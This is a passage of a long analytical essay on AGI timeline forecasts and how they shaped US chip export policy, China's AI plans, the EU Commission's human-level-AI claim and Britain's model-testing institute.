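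The two sides still disagree widely about the long term. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. Kokotajlo's group thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, and it expects methods of controlling AI to fail as it becomes superhuman.

On policy, all five wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems, and they thought secret, rapid improvement of AI inside a company would be dangerous. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values, and that society shouldn't rely on alignment as its only defence. Some of this goes beyond what one would expect from people who doubt that superintelligence is possible, because secrecy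 would matter less if progress inside a laboratory couldn't do much harm before deployment.

### How the gradualists' reasons fared in 2026

Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think current methods are inadequate. LeCun, who has left Meta to work on an alternative, argues that models trained mainly on text don't learn enough about the physical world to plan in it. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. Marcus has argued for years that such systems fail on problems unlike those in their training data.

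Benchmark results count against the idea that these methods were about to stall. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded a best score of 0.5% in March 2026 and 62.7% in September under its standard conditions. This is especially awkward for Marcus. LeCun can fairly reply that a high benchmark score doesn't show human-level intelligence, but it has become riskier to predict what these models will never do.

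Narayanan and Kapoor had expected saturation, so the scores don't count against them. They predicted slow adoption, and business surveys are broadly consistent with that. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 22% of American firms used AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same Census Bureau question. That is a rise of about six percentage points a year. The electric motor's share of factory power rose by 2.4 points a year between 1899 and 1919, so AI seems to be spreading faster, but the measures aren't equivalent. A firm counts as an AI user even if it uses AI for very little, while the motor figures measure how much of the factories' power came from motors.

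An average across all firms is also a poor guide to the few that matter most in *AI 2027*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote in February that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". Around the same time Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted in *monday ai radar 12*, wrote that the leading American laboratories had begun automating large parts of their research and engineering. AI companies can adopt new tools in weeks because their staff understand them, most of the work is already on computers and no regulator has to approve the change. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore weak evidence about the speed of AI research, though it is strong evidence about wages and hospitals.

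In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that AI yet speeds up AI research enough for progress to run away, and he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they gave agents unpublished research questions from two papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the work comes from people with a position to defend, since Narayanan and Kapoor list it in *At a glance* among their own team's research. Still, the study suggests that judgement about what to test limited automated research more than coding did.

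The economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They follow algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a company needs less computing power to reach a given capability. Existing algorithms affect how quickly researchers find better ones, often by leaving only the harder ideas. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the research. The strength of each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself, with no extra people or computing power, if

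a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries, b is their effect on AI capability, and c is the effect of AI capability on new discoveries. If a were 0.4, b 0.9 and c 0.5, the total, a + bc, would be 0.85. With people and chips held constant, each tenfold improvement in algorithms would then reduce their growth rate by about 29%. If a modest increase in AI's usefulness to researchers raised c to 0.83, the total would be about 1.15, and each tenfold improvement would instead raise the growth rate by about 40%.

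Cunningham and his co-authors then make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since the launch of coding agents, with signs that this figure has been rising. Naam is therefore probably right that an intelligence explosion hasn't started. But the effect is not small. At 9% per point, a ten-point rise in the index would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at the threshold, and companies are adding computing power as well.

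The estimate depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain both the data and the model are. The feedback could also weaken if companies run short of chips for experiments, good data or human judgement. Even if the feedback crossed the threshold, AI might improve rapidly at a narrow range of research tasks without becoming much more useful elsewhere. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), finds that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without running away, and that much depends on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. If research speed doubled every month, progress would overwhelm a government that could cope with a doubling every two years.

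### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their minds about why AI seems to spread so fast. At first they dismissed the feeling as a bias, since people always think the change they are living through is the largest. By September 2025 they thought it had a real cause. People used to have years to get used to a technology while prices fell and equipment reached them, but AI companies release new abilities to everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They now think this has probably sped up AI's spread slightly, though much less than it seems. They also said they should have recommended resilience to diffuse harms as well as catastrophes, after chatbots' effects on some users' mental health surprised most observers.

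Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and White House officials were soon making gradualist arguments too. Narayanan and Kapoor called the new interest strange, because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They said that, by the same reasoning, a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. This is consistent, but it makes their view hard to test until the effects on society are visible, and by then a government might have little time left to respond. They hope to reduce this problem by turning their agent-testing project, HAL, into an early warning system for capabilities that could have large effects.

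Their largest concession concerns recursive self-improvement. In the September 2025 guide, they write that AI research is "nowhere close" to it, but acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if companies achieve it. In his July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan made the exception part of his main argument. He said the framework was correct unless and until a discontinuity occurred, such as recursive self-improvement, and that people should take that possibility seriously. He still expected AI's effects to unfold over decades, as he told Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), and he denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

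## Washington's turn away from the near-term view in 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model similar to OpenAI's o1. Anyone could download it for free, and DeepSeek said that training the model it was built on had cost less than $6 million. A week later, American stocks lost more than $1 trillion, according to *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025). Trump called the release a "wake-up call" but also welcomed cheaper AI (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*).

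Over the rest of the year, Trump's AI advisers put less emphasis on denying China powerful AI and more on selling American technology as widely as possible.

### What people concluded from R1

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, took R1 as an argument against regulation. He wrote on 27 January that it showed the race would be very competitive, and added that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (quoted in Quartz). But Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so the model can't have been Trump's reason. Meyer also pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for its own AI companies.

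The law firm Mintz (2025) thought R1 was a reason to question the administration's hands-off approach. It reported that lawmakers and companies wanted tighter chip controls and clearer federal standards.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls backfired because Chinese engineers who couldn't get enough chips learned to use them efficiently. Once China makes its own advanced chips, it argues, those engineers will have both efficiency and computing power.

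Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought R1 made chip controls more important. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He judged DeepSeek's underlying model, V3, to be about a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier. A company that was merely keeping up with the trend would therefore have spent less than those models cost by a factor of

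4 × 2 = 8

Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars to train a comparable model. If it spent $40 million, the trend implies a cost of $5 million for V3, close to the $6 million DeepSeek reported. That figure leaves out research and equipment. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, worth about $1 billion. In Amodei's view, the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected drop in cost.

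Amodei still expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips. He argued that China could smuggle tens of thousands, but hardly millions. His company competes with DeepSeek, and he had called for stronger export controls a few weeks earlier, so his conclusion was predictable, but his arithmetic is a good answer to the claim that R1 had overturned the economics of AI.

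R1 was little evidence of whether the controls worked, because they had hardly begun to have an effect. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Meyer that they had reduced China's training capacity by only 10 to 15% and might need another year or two to have a serious effect. The scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020 predicts that training with 15% less computing power would raise a model's loss by less than 1%. A shortage that small could not have stopped DeepSeek or explained much of its ingenuity.

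### What the new officials believed

Vice President JD Vance came closest to the near-term view. On 11 February 2025, he told an international summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He sounded more worried in an interview published on 21 May, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). He told the columnist that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", which was *AI 2027* (exchange reproduced in Pethokoukis, 2025, *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*). Vance thought people might "wake up very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity". Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

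That Vance read the scenario doesn't mean he believed it, and he gave no date for AGI. But he doubted a pause because of the same race argument made during the Biden years.

Sacks rejected much of that argument. On 9 August he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) sets out his reasons. Sacks argued that five American companies kept overtaking one another with models that scored about the same on benchmarks, whereas the doomers had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave all the others behind. He added that the models still needed people to give them context, check their output and choose their goals. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

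This is good evidence that no company had a runaway lead in August 2025, but much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, since five companies can approach it at the same pace. Most people who expect a runaway lead think it will begin only when AI does most of the research, and nobody claimed that AI was doing that then. Sacks himself wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

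Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further in a post on X late that summer. He called the idea of imminent AGI harmful, "a distraction" and "now effectively proven wrong" (also quoted in Transformer). Events in 2025 could make a forecast for 2027 or 2030 less likely to come true, but they could not prove it wrong.

Other officials reached similar conclusions about the economy without discussing AGI. TIME reported that in September Andrew Johnston of the White House Council of Economic Advisers told an Anthropic event that enormous job losses would require "enormous productivity gains", which AI had not yet produced. At the same event, Anthropic's Jack Clark predicted that AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027.

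### Winning as market share

If AGI is near, the United States and China are in something like a race to build it first, and every advanced chip sold to China may help China win. If AGI is far off, their competition looks more like the one between mobile phone systems, and when America refuses to sell China a chip, the order goes to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips.

In Pittsburgh on 15 July 2025, Sacks said that if American companies had 80% of the AI market in five years, "it means we won", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. If Huawei had 80%, he said, America would have done something very wrong. MeriTalk reported that on another occasion he applied the same figure to the American share of the world's computing power. In September Krishnan told a conference that "the metric is market share", counting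 chips, models and applications together as the American "stack". Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) notes that that share is hard to calculate.

America can gain market share in one of those layers while losing it in another. For example, if a Chinese company trains a popular model on Nvidia chips, America's share of the chip market rises and its share of the model market may fall.

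The strategy also needs more confidence about timelines than its supporters usually acknowledged. Suppose a batch of chips sold to China brings the United States one unit of benefit, in revenue and influence, but does ten units of harm if AGI arrives while the chips are still in use. With a probability p of AGI in that period, the sale is worthwhile if

1 > 10p

so p must be below 10%. An official who puts it at 2% should sell. One who puts it at 20% should refuse, although he thinks AGI will probably come too late to matter. The ratio of ten is invented, and someone who thought the chips would make little difference to China would choose a smaller one. Still, "AGI probably won't arrive soon" is not enough to justify selling, and this may be why Krishnan's stronger claim was attractive.

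### The Diffusion Rule and the Action Plan

The administration abandoned Biden's Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Nvidia had opposed the rule, and Kharon, a company that analyses sanctions and trade risks, noted that the official reasons matched the industry's criticisms. The criticisms were still reasonable, at least for anyone who didn't expect AGI soon.

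Officials didn't drop the controls on China that day. They warned companies about using Huawei's chips, and about letting American chips train Chinese models.

The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) followed on 23 July. The law firm Katten counts more than 90 federal actions in it. The plan would speed up the building of data centres and offer allies complete packages of American hardware, models, software and standards. Trump's introductory statement says that AI and similar technologies could "reshape the global balance of power", which is consistent with the San Francisco view. But the plan defines global dominance mainly as getting other countries to use American products, and it gives no date for AGI.

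The AI Action Plan also included some protection in case the administration was wrong about timelines. It directed agencies to test the most advanced models for national security risks and to support research on controlling AI. PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* reports that the plan also called for expanded export controls on adversaries. About a week earlier, the administration had agreed to resume AI chip sales to China.

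### H20 and H200 chips

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after Washington tightened its rules in October 2023. The chip is relatively poor at training models but good at running finished ones. Amodei asked for a ban on it in January 2025. In April the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and sales stopped.

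In mid-July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the administration promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. On 8 December he said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. He still excluded Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

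The market-share strategy explains part of this. Chinese companies that use H20s keep writing software for Nvidia's system, which makes a later switch to Huawei more expensive. Sacks had similarly argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China would have less reason to build its own. But these chips also help Chinese companies run or train their models, which the Commerce Department had warned about in May.

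The percentage fees make more sense as the price of a commercial deal than as a result of either view of AGI. A fee does not make the chips any safer in Chinese hands, and it makes them harder to sell, which is a drawback if selling them helps America win. Trade diplomacy also mattered, since Lutnick linked the H20 decision to an agreement for China to supply rare-earth magnets.

Nvidia stood to gain billions of dollars and had direct access to the president. Fortune (2025) describes Huang as a guest at the Action Plan's launch, which Sacks's podcast co-hosted. Transformer lists other ties: Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, and Nvidia had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Sacks had backed several AI companies, though Lichtenberg reports that Sacks's firm moved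 to sell its stakes in two of them when he became an adviser.

Lobbying probably explains the timing and terms of the chip decisions better than beliefs about AGI do. Washington banned chip sales in April and allowed them in July, so those beliefs were not guiding policy very closely. But officials who already doubt that AGI is near are easier to lobby, because they see less to lose. In September Amodei complained that some officials "don't seem to get it" and still thought of AI as an economic race to spread American technology.

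### The disappointment of GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, many people had expected an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Sam Altman encouraged that expectation. In January he had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and at the launch he compared using GPT-5 to talking to an expert with a doctorate.

GPT-5 was a set of models, with software that sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned at length. This software malfunctioned on the first day, and many users got weaker answers. Others missed the warmer manner of an older model, and OpenAI soon restored that model. GPT-5 was still among the best models available, but it was only moderately better than o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, released in April. The improvement over the original GPT-4 of March 2023 was larger, but OpenAI had released the intermediate improvements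 one at a time, so GPT-5 contained few surprises.

Sacks published his post two days after GPT-5 launched. On 25 August, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Altman no longer found the term AGI useful. The repeal of the Diffusion Rule, the H20 reversal and the Action Plan all came before GPT-5, so it didn't cause the change of policy. It did give a convenient argument to officials who had already chosen to prioritise market share, and it probably persuaded some who were undecided.

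The modest release was much too weak as evidence to prove anyone wrong. Suppose an official had given AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. If she thought such a release was half as likely if AGI would arrive by then as if it would not, she should have lowered her estimate to about 18%. To lower it to 2%, roughly what "effectively proven wrong" means, she would have had to think the release was 21 times as likely if AGI would not arrive by 2030.

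Measures of capability kept rising. METR, a Californian non-profit, estimates how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. When GPT-5 came out, METR put this at about two and a quarter hours, compared with an hour and a half for o3. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November). From February to August, the figure doubled about every three months. METR later corrected its method and reduced some recent values by up to 20%, but taking 20% off GPT-5's figure would still leave the doubling time under four months.

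The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a less dramatic picture. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025, a rate of about 11.5 points a year. That is below the average Epoch reports since April 2024, about 15, but above the earlier average of about 8. Epoch launched the index that autumn, so nobody could have consulted it in August.

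These measures show that progress had not stopped, which officials needed to know before treating GPT-5 as a turning point. They don't show that AGI was near, because METR's tasks come mostly from software and research, and a model that succeeds half the time still needs the human checking that Sacks described.

### The mood at the end of the year

Talk of an investment bubble grew after GPT-5. Altman said in August that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. In November he put OpenAI's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and its annual revenue at a little over $20 billion. The commitments averaged $175 billion a year, almost nine times the revenue. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing, Sacks replied on 6 November that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said that if one of the five leading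 companies failed, the others would take its place.

Investors can lose money on a technology that works, as many railway shareholders did. A crash would still have weakened the case for short timelines, because most of these forecasts depend on continued growth in spending on computing power.

Late in the year, Daniel Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat behind *AI 2027*. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus reported that Krishnan was angry at having been misled, and complained that America had built its whole national policy around a fantasy. But Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved by only two years, and if any policy had rested on imminent AGI, it was Biden's, which Trump's officials had spent the year dismantling.

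Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was harder for the near-term camp to dismiss. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October that AGI was about a decade away. He said agents could not yet learn continually from their work or use a computer reliably, and had helped him little when he wrote unusual code. Sceptics shared the interview widely, but Karpathy considered himself an optimist by any standard except San Francisco's. A government that accepted his estimate would still have had a great deal to prepare for, because chip factories and power stations operate for much longer than ten years. Karpathy based part of his case on the coding agents available that autumn, and he later said they became far better in December.

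## What Beijing, Brussels and other capitals believe

The race argument that spread through Washington in 2024 depends partly on what China's leaders believe. If they expect AGI within a few years, they have reason to put almost everything else aside to build it first. But if they mainly want AI in factories and hospitals, the United States would have no rival in a crash programme to build AGI, and starting one might persuade Beijing to compete.

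In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* called the story of a two-country race "powerful, yet misleading". Six months later the Chinese government put AGI into its new five-year plan.

### China's official plans

China's State Council published its AI+ Initiative on 26 August 2025. The council wants AI used throughout science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It expects more than 70% take-up of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It set no target for AGI.

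These targets don't fit the gradualist view well, although a government that cares most about adoption may seem to hold it. The council expects AI to spread as widely within five years as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it to over decades. Part of the difference is probably in what gets counted, since a phone with a built-in assistant is an AI-equipped device even if its owner never uses the assistant for anything important. Still, Chinese officials evidently believe that a state can greatly speed up diffusion.

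The 15th Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, translates a sentence in which the government promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AGI or simply general-purpose AI. Qian thinks it was safe to read it as general-purpose AI in 2017, when Beijing used the term in its first national AI plan. In the 2026 plan, that reading would be repetitive, because the next sentence mentions "general-purpose large models" separately.

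This is a good argument about what the phrase means, but it shows little about how strong the commitment is. Qian, too, calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, had already used the same term in April 2023. "Explore" is a mild verb for a plan of this kind, AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary, and the government gave no date.

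### Chinese companies and scientists

Several Chinese companies are much less cautious. DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng has said his lab is betting on three routes to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality (models that handle images and sound as well as text). Alibaba chief executive Wu Yongming told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

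Wu also argues that AI can't improve itself indefinitely by studying a fixed stock of text, which contains only what people have already expressed. He thinks it will have to work in the physical world, collect its own data and use the results to improve its own design. Alibaba sells the computing power this would require, so he has a commercial reason to predict it. The head of Z.ai described a similar process shortly before the company went public.

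Analysts used to treat DeepSeek as the only Chinese laboratory that was serious about AGI. In afraw's *Topology of "China AI"*, an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company called DeepSeek's success a unique case that nobody could copy. If so, Liang's ambitions are a poor guide to anyone else's. Qian thinks the view of DeepSeek as an exception is out of date, because other start-ups and members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences now also name AGI as their goal.

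Many leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models are enough to reach AGI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began research on robots and intelligence in the 1980s, describes three stages: language models interact with people, then agents act in virtual worlds, and finally machines with bodies act in the real one. He thinks researchers were wrong to study reasoning separately from the body and its surroundings. A machine that pushes a cup off a table and watches it fall learns something about cause and effect that it may not learn from reading about cups. Zhu Song-chun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants machines to learn values and social skills in a similar way, from human examples. Others are less critical of current methods. The Turing Award winner Andrew Yao considers bodies crucial to understanding the physical world, but expects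 large models to remain the foundation.

Anyone who accepts Zhang's account should expect AGI later than San Francisco does, because physical learning is slow. A robot that needs 30 seconds to attempt a task can make only 2,880 attempts in a day, whereas a coding agent could run that many tests in minutes. The expected date also depends on how AGI is defined. If AI did nearly all office work in 2029 but couldn't tidy a kitchen, an American executive might announce AGI, while Zhang might say that the last stage had hardly begun.

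A harsher critic, Wang Peng of the Tencent Research Institute, argues that the whole industry is on the wrong path. Qian published a machine translation of his essay as *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start*. Wang relies on Demis Hassabis's view that current models can't plan far ahead or keep learning after training, lack real creativity, and have very uneven abilities. Hassabis told an interviewer that the present path might not lead to the crucial abilities. Wang draws the much stronger conclusion that it doesn't lead to AGI. By Wang's own account, Hassabis still expected AGI in five to eight years.

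Wang's other argument is that demand for computing grows exponentially while electricity supply grows by roughly constant amounts. He says the computing used to train the best models has doubled every three to four months for a decade, or about elevenfold a year. Aschenbrenner's estimate was much lower, at 3.2 times a year. Between 2026 and 2033, the year in which Wang expects China to finish a giant hydroelectric project in Tibet, the two rates give very different totals:

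11^7 ≈ 19 million

3.2^7 ≈ 3,400

Wang has probably exaggerated how soon electricity will limit scaling, and chips are also getting more efficient. Even so, no country could expand its electricity supply fast enough to keep up with the slower growth in demand for long. A shortage of power would eventually force companies to stop scaling, but they could reach AGI before then.

Chinese companies have a reason to like theories in which computing power matters less, since American export controls limit their access to it. China also makes more robots and has more factories to put them in. Qian notes that Americans have the opposite bias, since they have plenty of chips and less manufacturing. Neither bias is evidence of which theory is right.

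Chinese laboratories also do some of what San Francisco calls recursive self-improvement, but they don't use the term. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute claimed that one of its systems had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the start-up MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said AI was writing 80% of its new code. These are the organisations' own claims, and a hundred new designs may include few good ones. Even so, it would be a mistake to judge Chinese ambitions by the terms laboratories use, because a company that wants cheaper software will automate programming whatever it believes about AGI.

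### Is China preparing to race?

The case that Beijing cares mainly about diffusion rests on the goals it sets for officials and on statements by people close to policy. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, says that delivering AI to everyone matters more to the country than the "grand narrative" of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has said much the same. Qian thinks the state probably supports robots because of a low birth rate and a shrinking workforce.

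China's treatment of foreign chips is stronger evidence that Beijing does not expect AGI soon. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, reports that after Washington agreed to sell China the H200, Beijing required its companies to get approval before buying any. Remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggested that none had been sold by the spring of 2026. A government that expected AGI in 2028 would be unwise to keep its best laboratories waiting for chips. The requirement makes far more sense if Beijing thinks it has time to build its own chip industry first, although officials may also have feared hidden surveillance features or a sudden cut in supply. Graylin has spent 35 years building technology businesses across the two countries and wants narrower export controls, so he has a stake in this reading. But the requirement is a matter of public policy, and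 it slows Chinese laboratories whatever the reason for it.

The case that Beijing is increasingly interested in AGI rests on the five-year plan and on whom the leadership listens to. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping. Zheng holds that AGI must be able to process data, sense its surroundings, including the people in them, and learn to act among them. According to Qian, state-backed laboratories have learned to justify AGI research as part of the AI+ Initiative. The Jamestown Foundation goes further and argues that AGI has become central to Beijing's AI strategy.

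Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Xi's published message from that study session was that China should become self-reliant in AI and concentrate on applications. Qian also points out that the five-year plan names fields, such as "swarm intelligence", that Chinese scientists had been promoting as routes to AGI. But the State Council had already used that phrase in its 2017 plan, so its appearance in the five-year plan doesn't show that scientists had recently won officials over.

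The view that Beijing only wants to spread the use of AI would be less plausible if the government gave one or two laboratories a large share of the country's advanced chips, or let companies buy every foreign chip they can get. Either step would sacrifice something Beijing now values to get ahead at the frontier. A ban on releasing the best Chinese models for anyone to download would be more ambiguous evidence, because Alibaba is already debating whether free models cost it too much revenue. There would be reason to doubt that Beijing is moving towards a race if, by about 2028, its promise to "explore" AGI had produced only ordinary research grants while officials still had to meet targets for AI adoption. More robots and better coding agents would not help decide between the two views, since people on both sides expect them.

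When a government changes its mind about AGI could also matter. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said in December 2025 that he was relieved China didn't seem convinced about AGI, but feared what would happen if it became convinced late. A country that believes it has a year or two to catch up may take risks it would refuse if it thought it had ten.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that when governments negotiated the EU's current long-term budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). Almost no other head of a public institution had made such a prediction.

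She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU commits 90% of its budget in advance, and the Commission could move less than 4% of the current one to meet new needs. She went on to say that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. Her argument depended only on the future being uncertain, and she also used floods and storms to make it. Taken literally, her forecast meant that AI would approach human reasoning before the new budget began. Yet she promised in the same speech that farm subsidies and regional aid would keep a central place in it.

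The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. About three months later, the Commission replied that it had drawn on its departments' professional knowledge and on scientific literature. It named Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). RTÉ reports that the ICCL later complained to the European Ombudsman that at least one link in the reply came from ChatGPT.

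On 10 November the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later it had more than 200 signatures. In the opening, reproduced in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the scientists describe her sources as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". Of her sources, they name the three executives but leave out Bengio, who has no AI company to promote. His 2023 estimate doesn't support her claim, however, because even its early end was 2028.

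Amodei is a more likely source for the date, since "next year" was the early end of his January 2025 forecast of 2026 or 2027. He is an executive with a financial interest, and he had defined what he was forecasting. The budget conference heard his forecast, or one like it, without the definition, the second year or the executive's name. The budget officials in the audience heard only that "we" expected it, so they could not tell whether the Commission had done any analysis of its own.

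A month before the speech, the Commission had already said in its AI Continent plan that it expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane (2025) quote the plan in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Shrishak and Birhane fear that this will use up Europeans' electricity and public money on the strength of a sales pitch. They point to Ireland, where data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024. But the EU would have reason to want more computing power even if AGI were decades away, so the forecast can't fully explain the target.

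A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*) that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planners should prepare for different scenarios. This is quite different from what the President said, but it is a sensible position and would have supported everything she asked for in May.

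The scientists were right that the analysis was missing, but their objection to the forecast itself was less persuasive. They complained that von der Leyen's sources lacked "empirical evidence and formal proof", but no forecast has a formal proof, including the earlier one for 2050. By September 2026 the best model could solve most of a set of unfamiliar puzzles on which earlier models had scored almost nothing. Her phrase "approach human reasoning" is vague enough that both she and her critics could claim to have been right.

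### Testing models in London and Brussels

Britain tried to avoid depending on company forecasts by hiring people who could examine the models. The AI Safety Institute, set up under Rishi Sunak, survived the change of government in 2024. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security. Its staff test leading models, in some cases before release, so ministers can learn what a new system can do from officials rather than from the company that sells it.

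The government's larger plans would look much the same if the institute didn't exist. In January 2025 Starmer adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of fifty recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. The plan focuses on growth, with special zones for data centres, wider use of AI in public services and a twentyfold increase in public computing for research by 2030. Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but ministers repeatedly postponed the bill.

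One explanation is that the institute's tests don't provide the forecasts a finance ministry needs. They can show that a model finds software flaws as well as a trained person, but not when AI will do most office work or how many tax inspectors the country will need in 2035. Starmer's ministers may also doubt that change will come fast, or find it easier to win support for growth than for regulation. Their spending fits all of these explanations, so it is weak evidence of what they believe about AGI.

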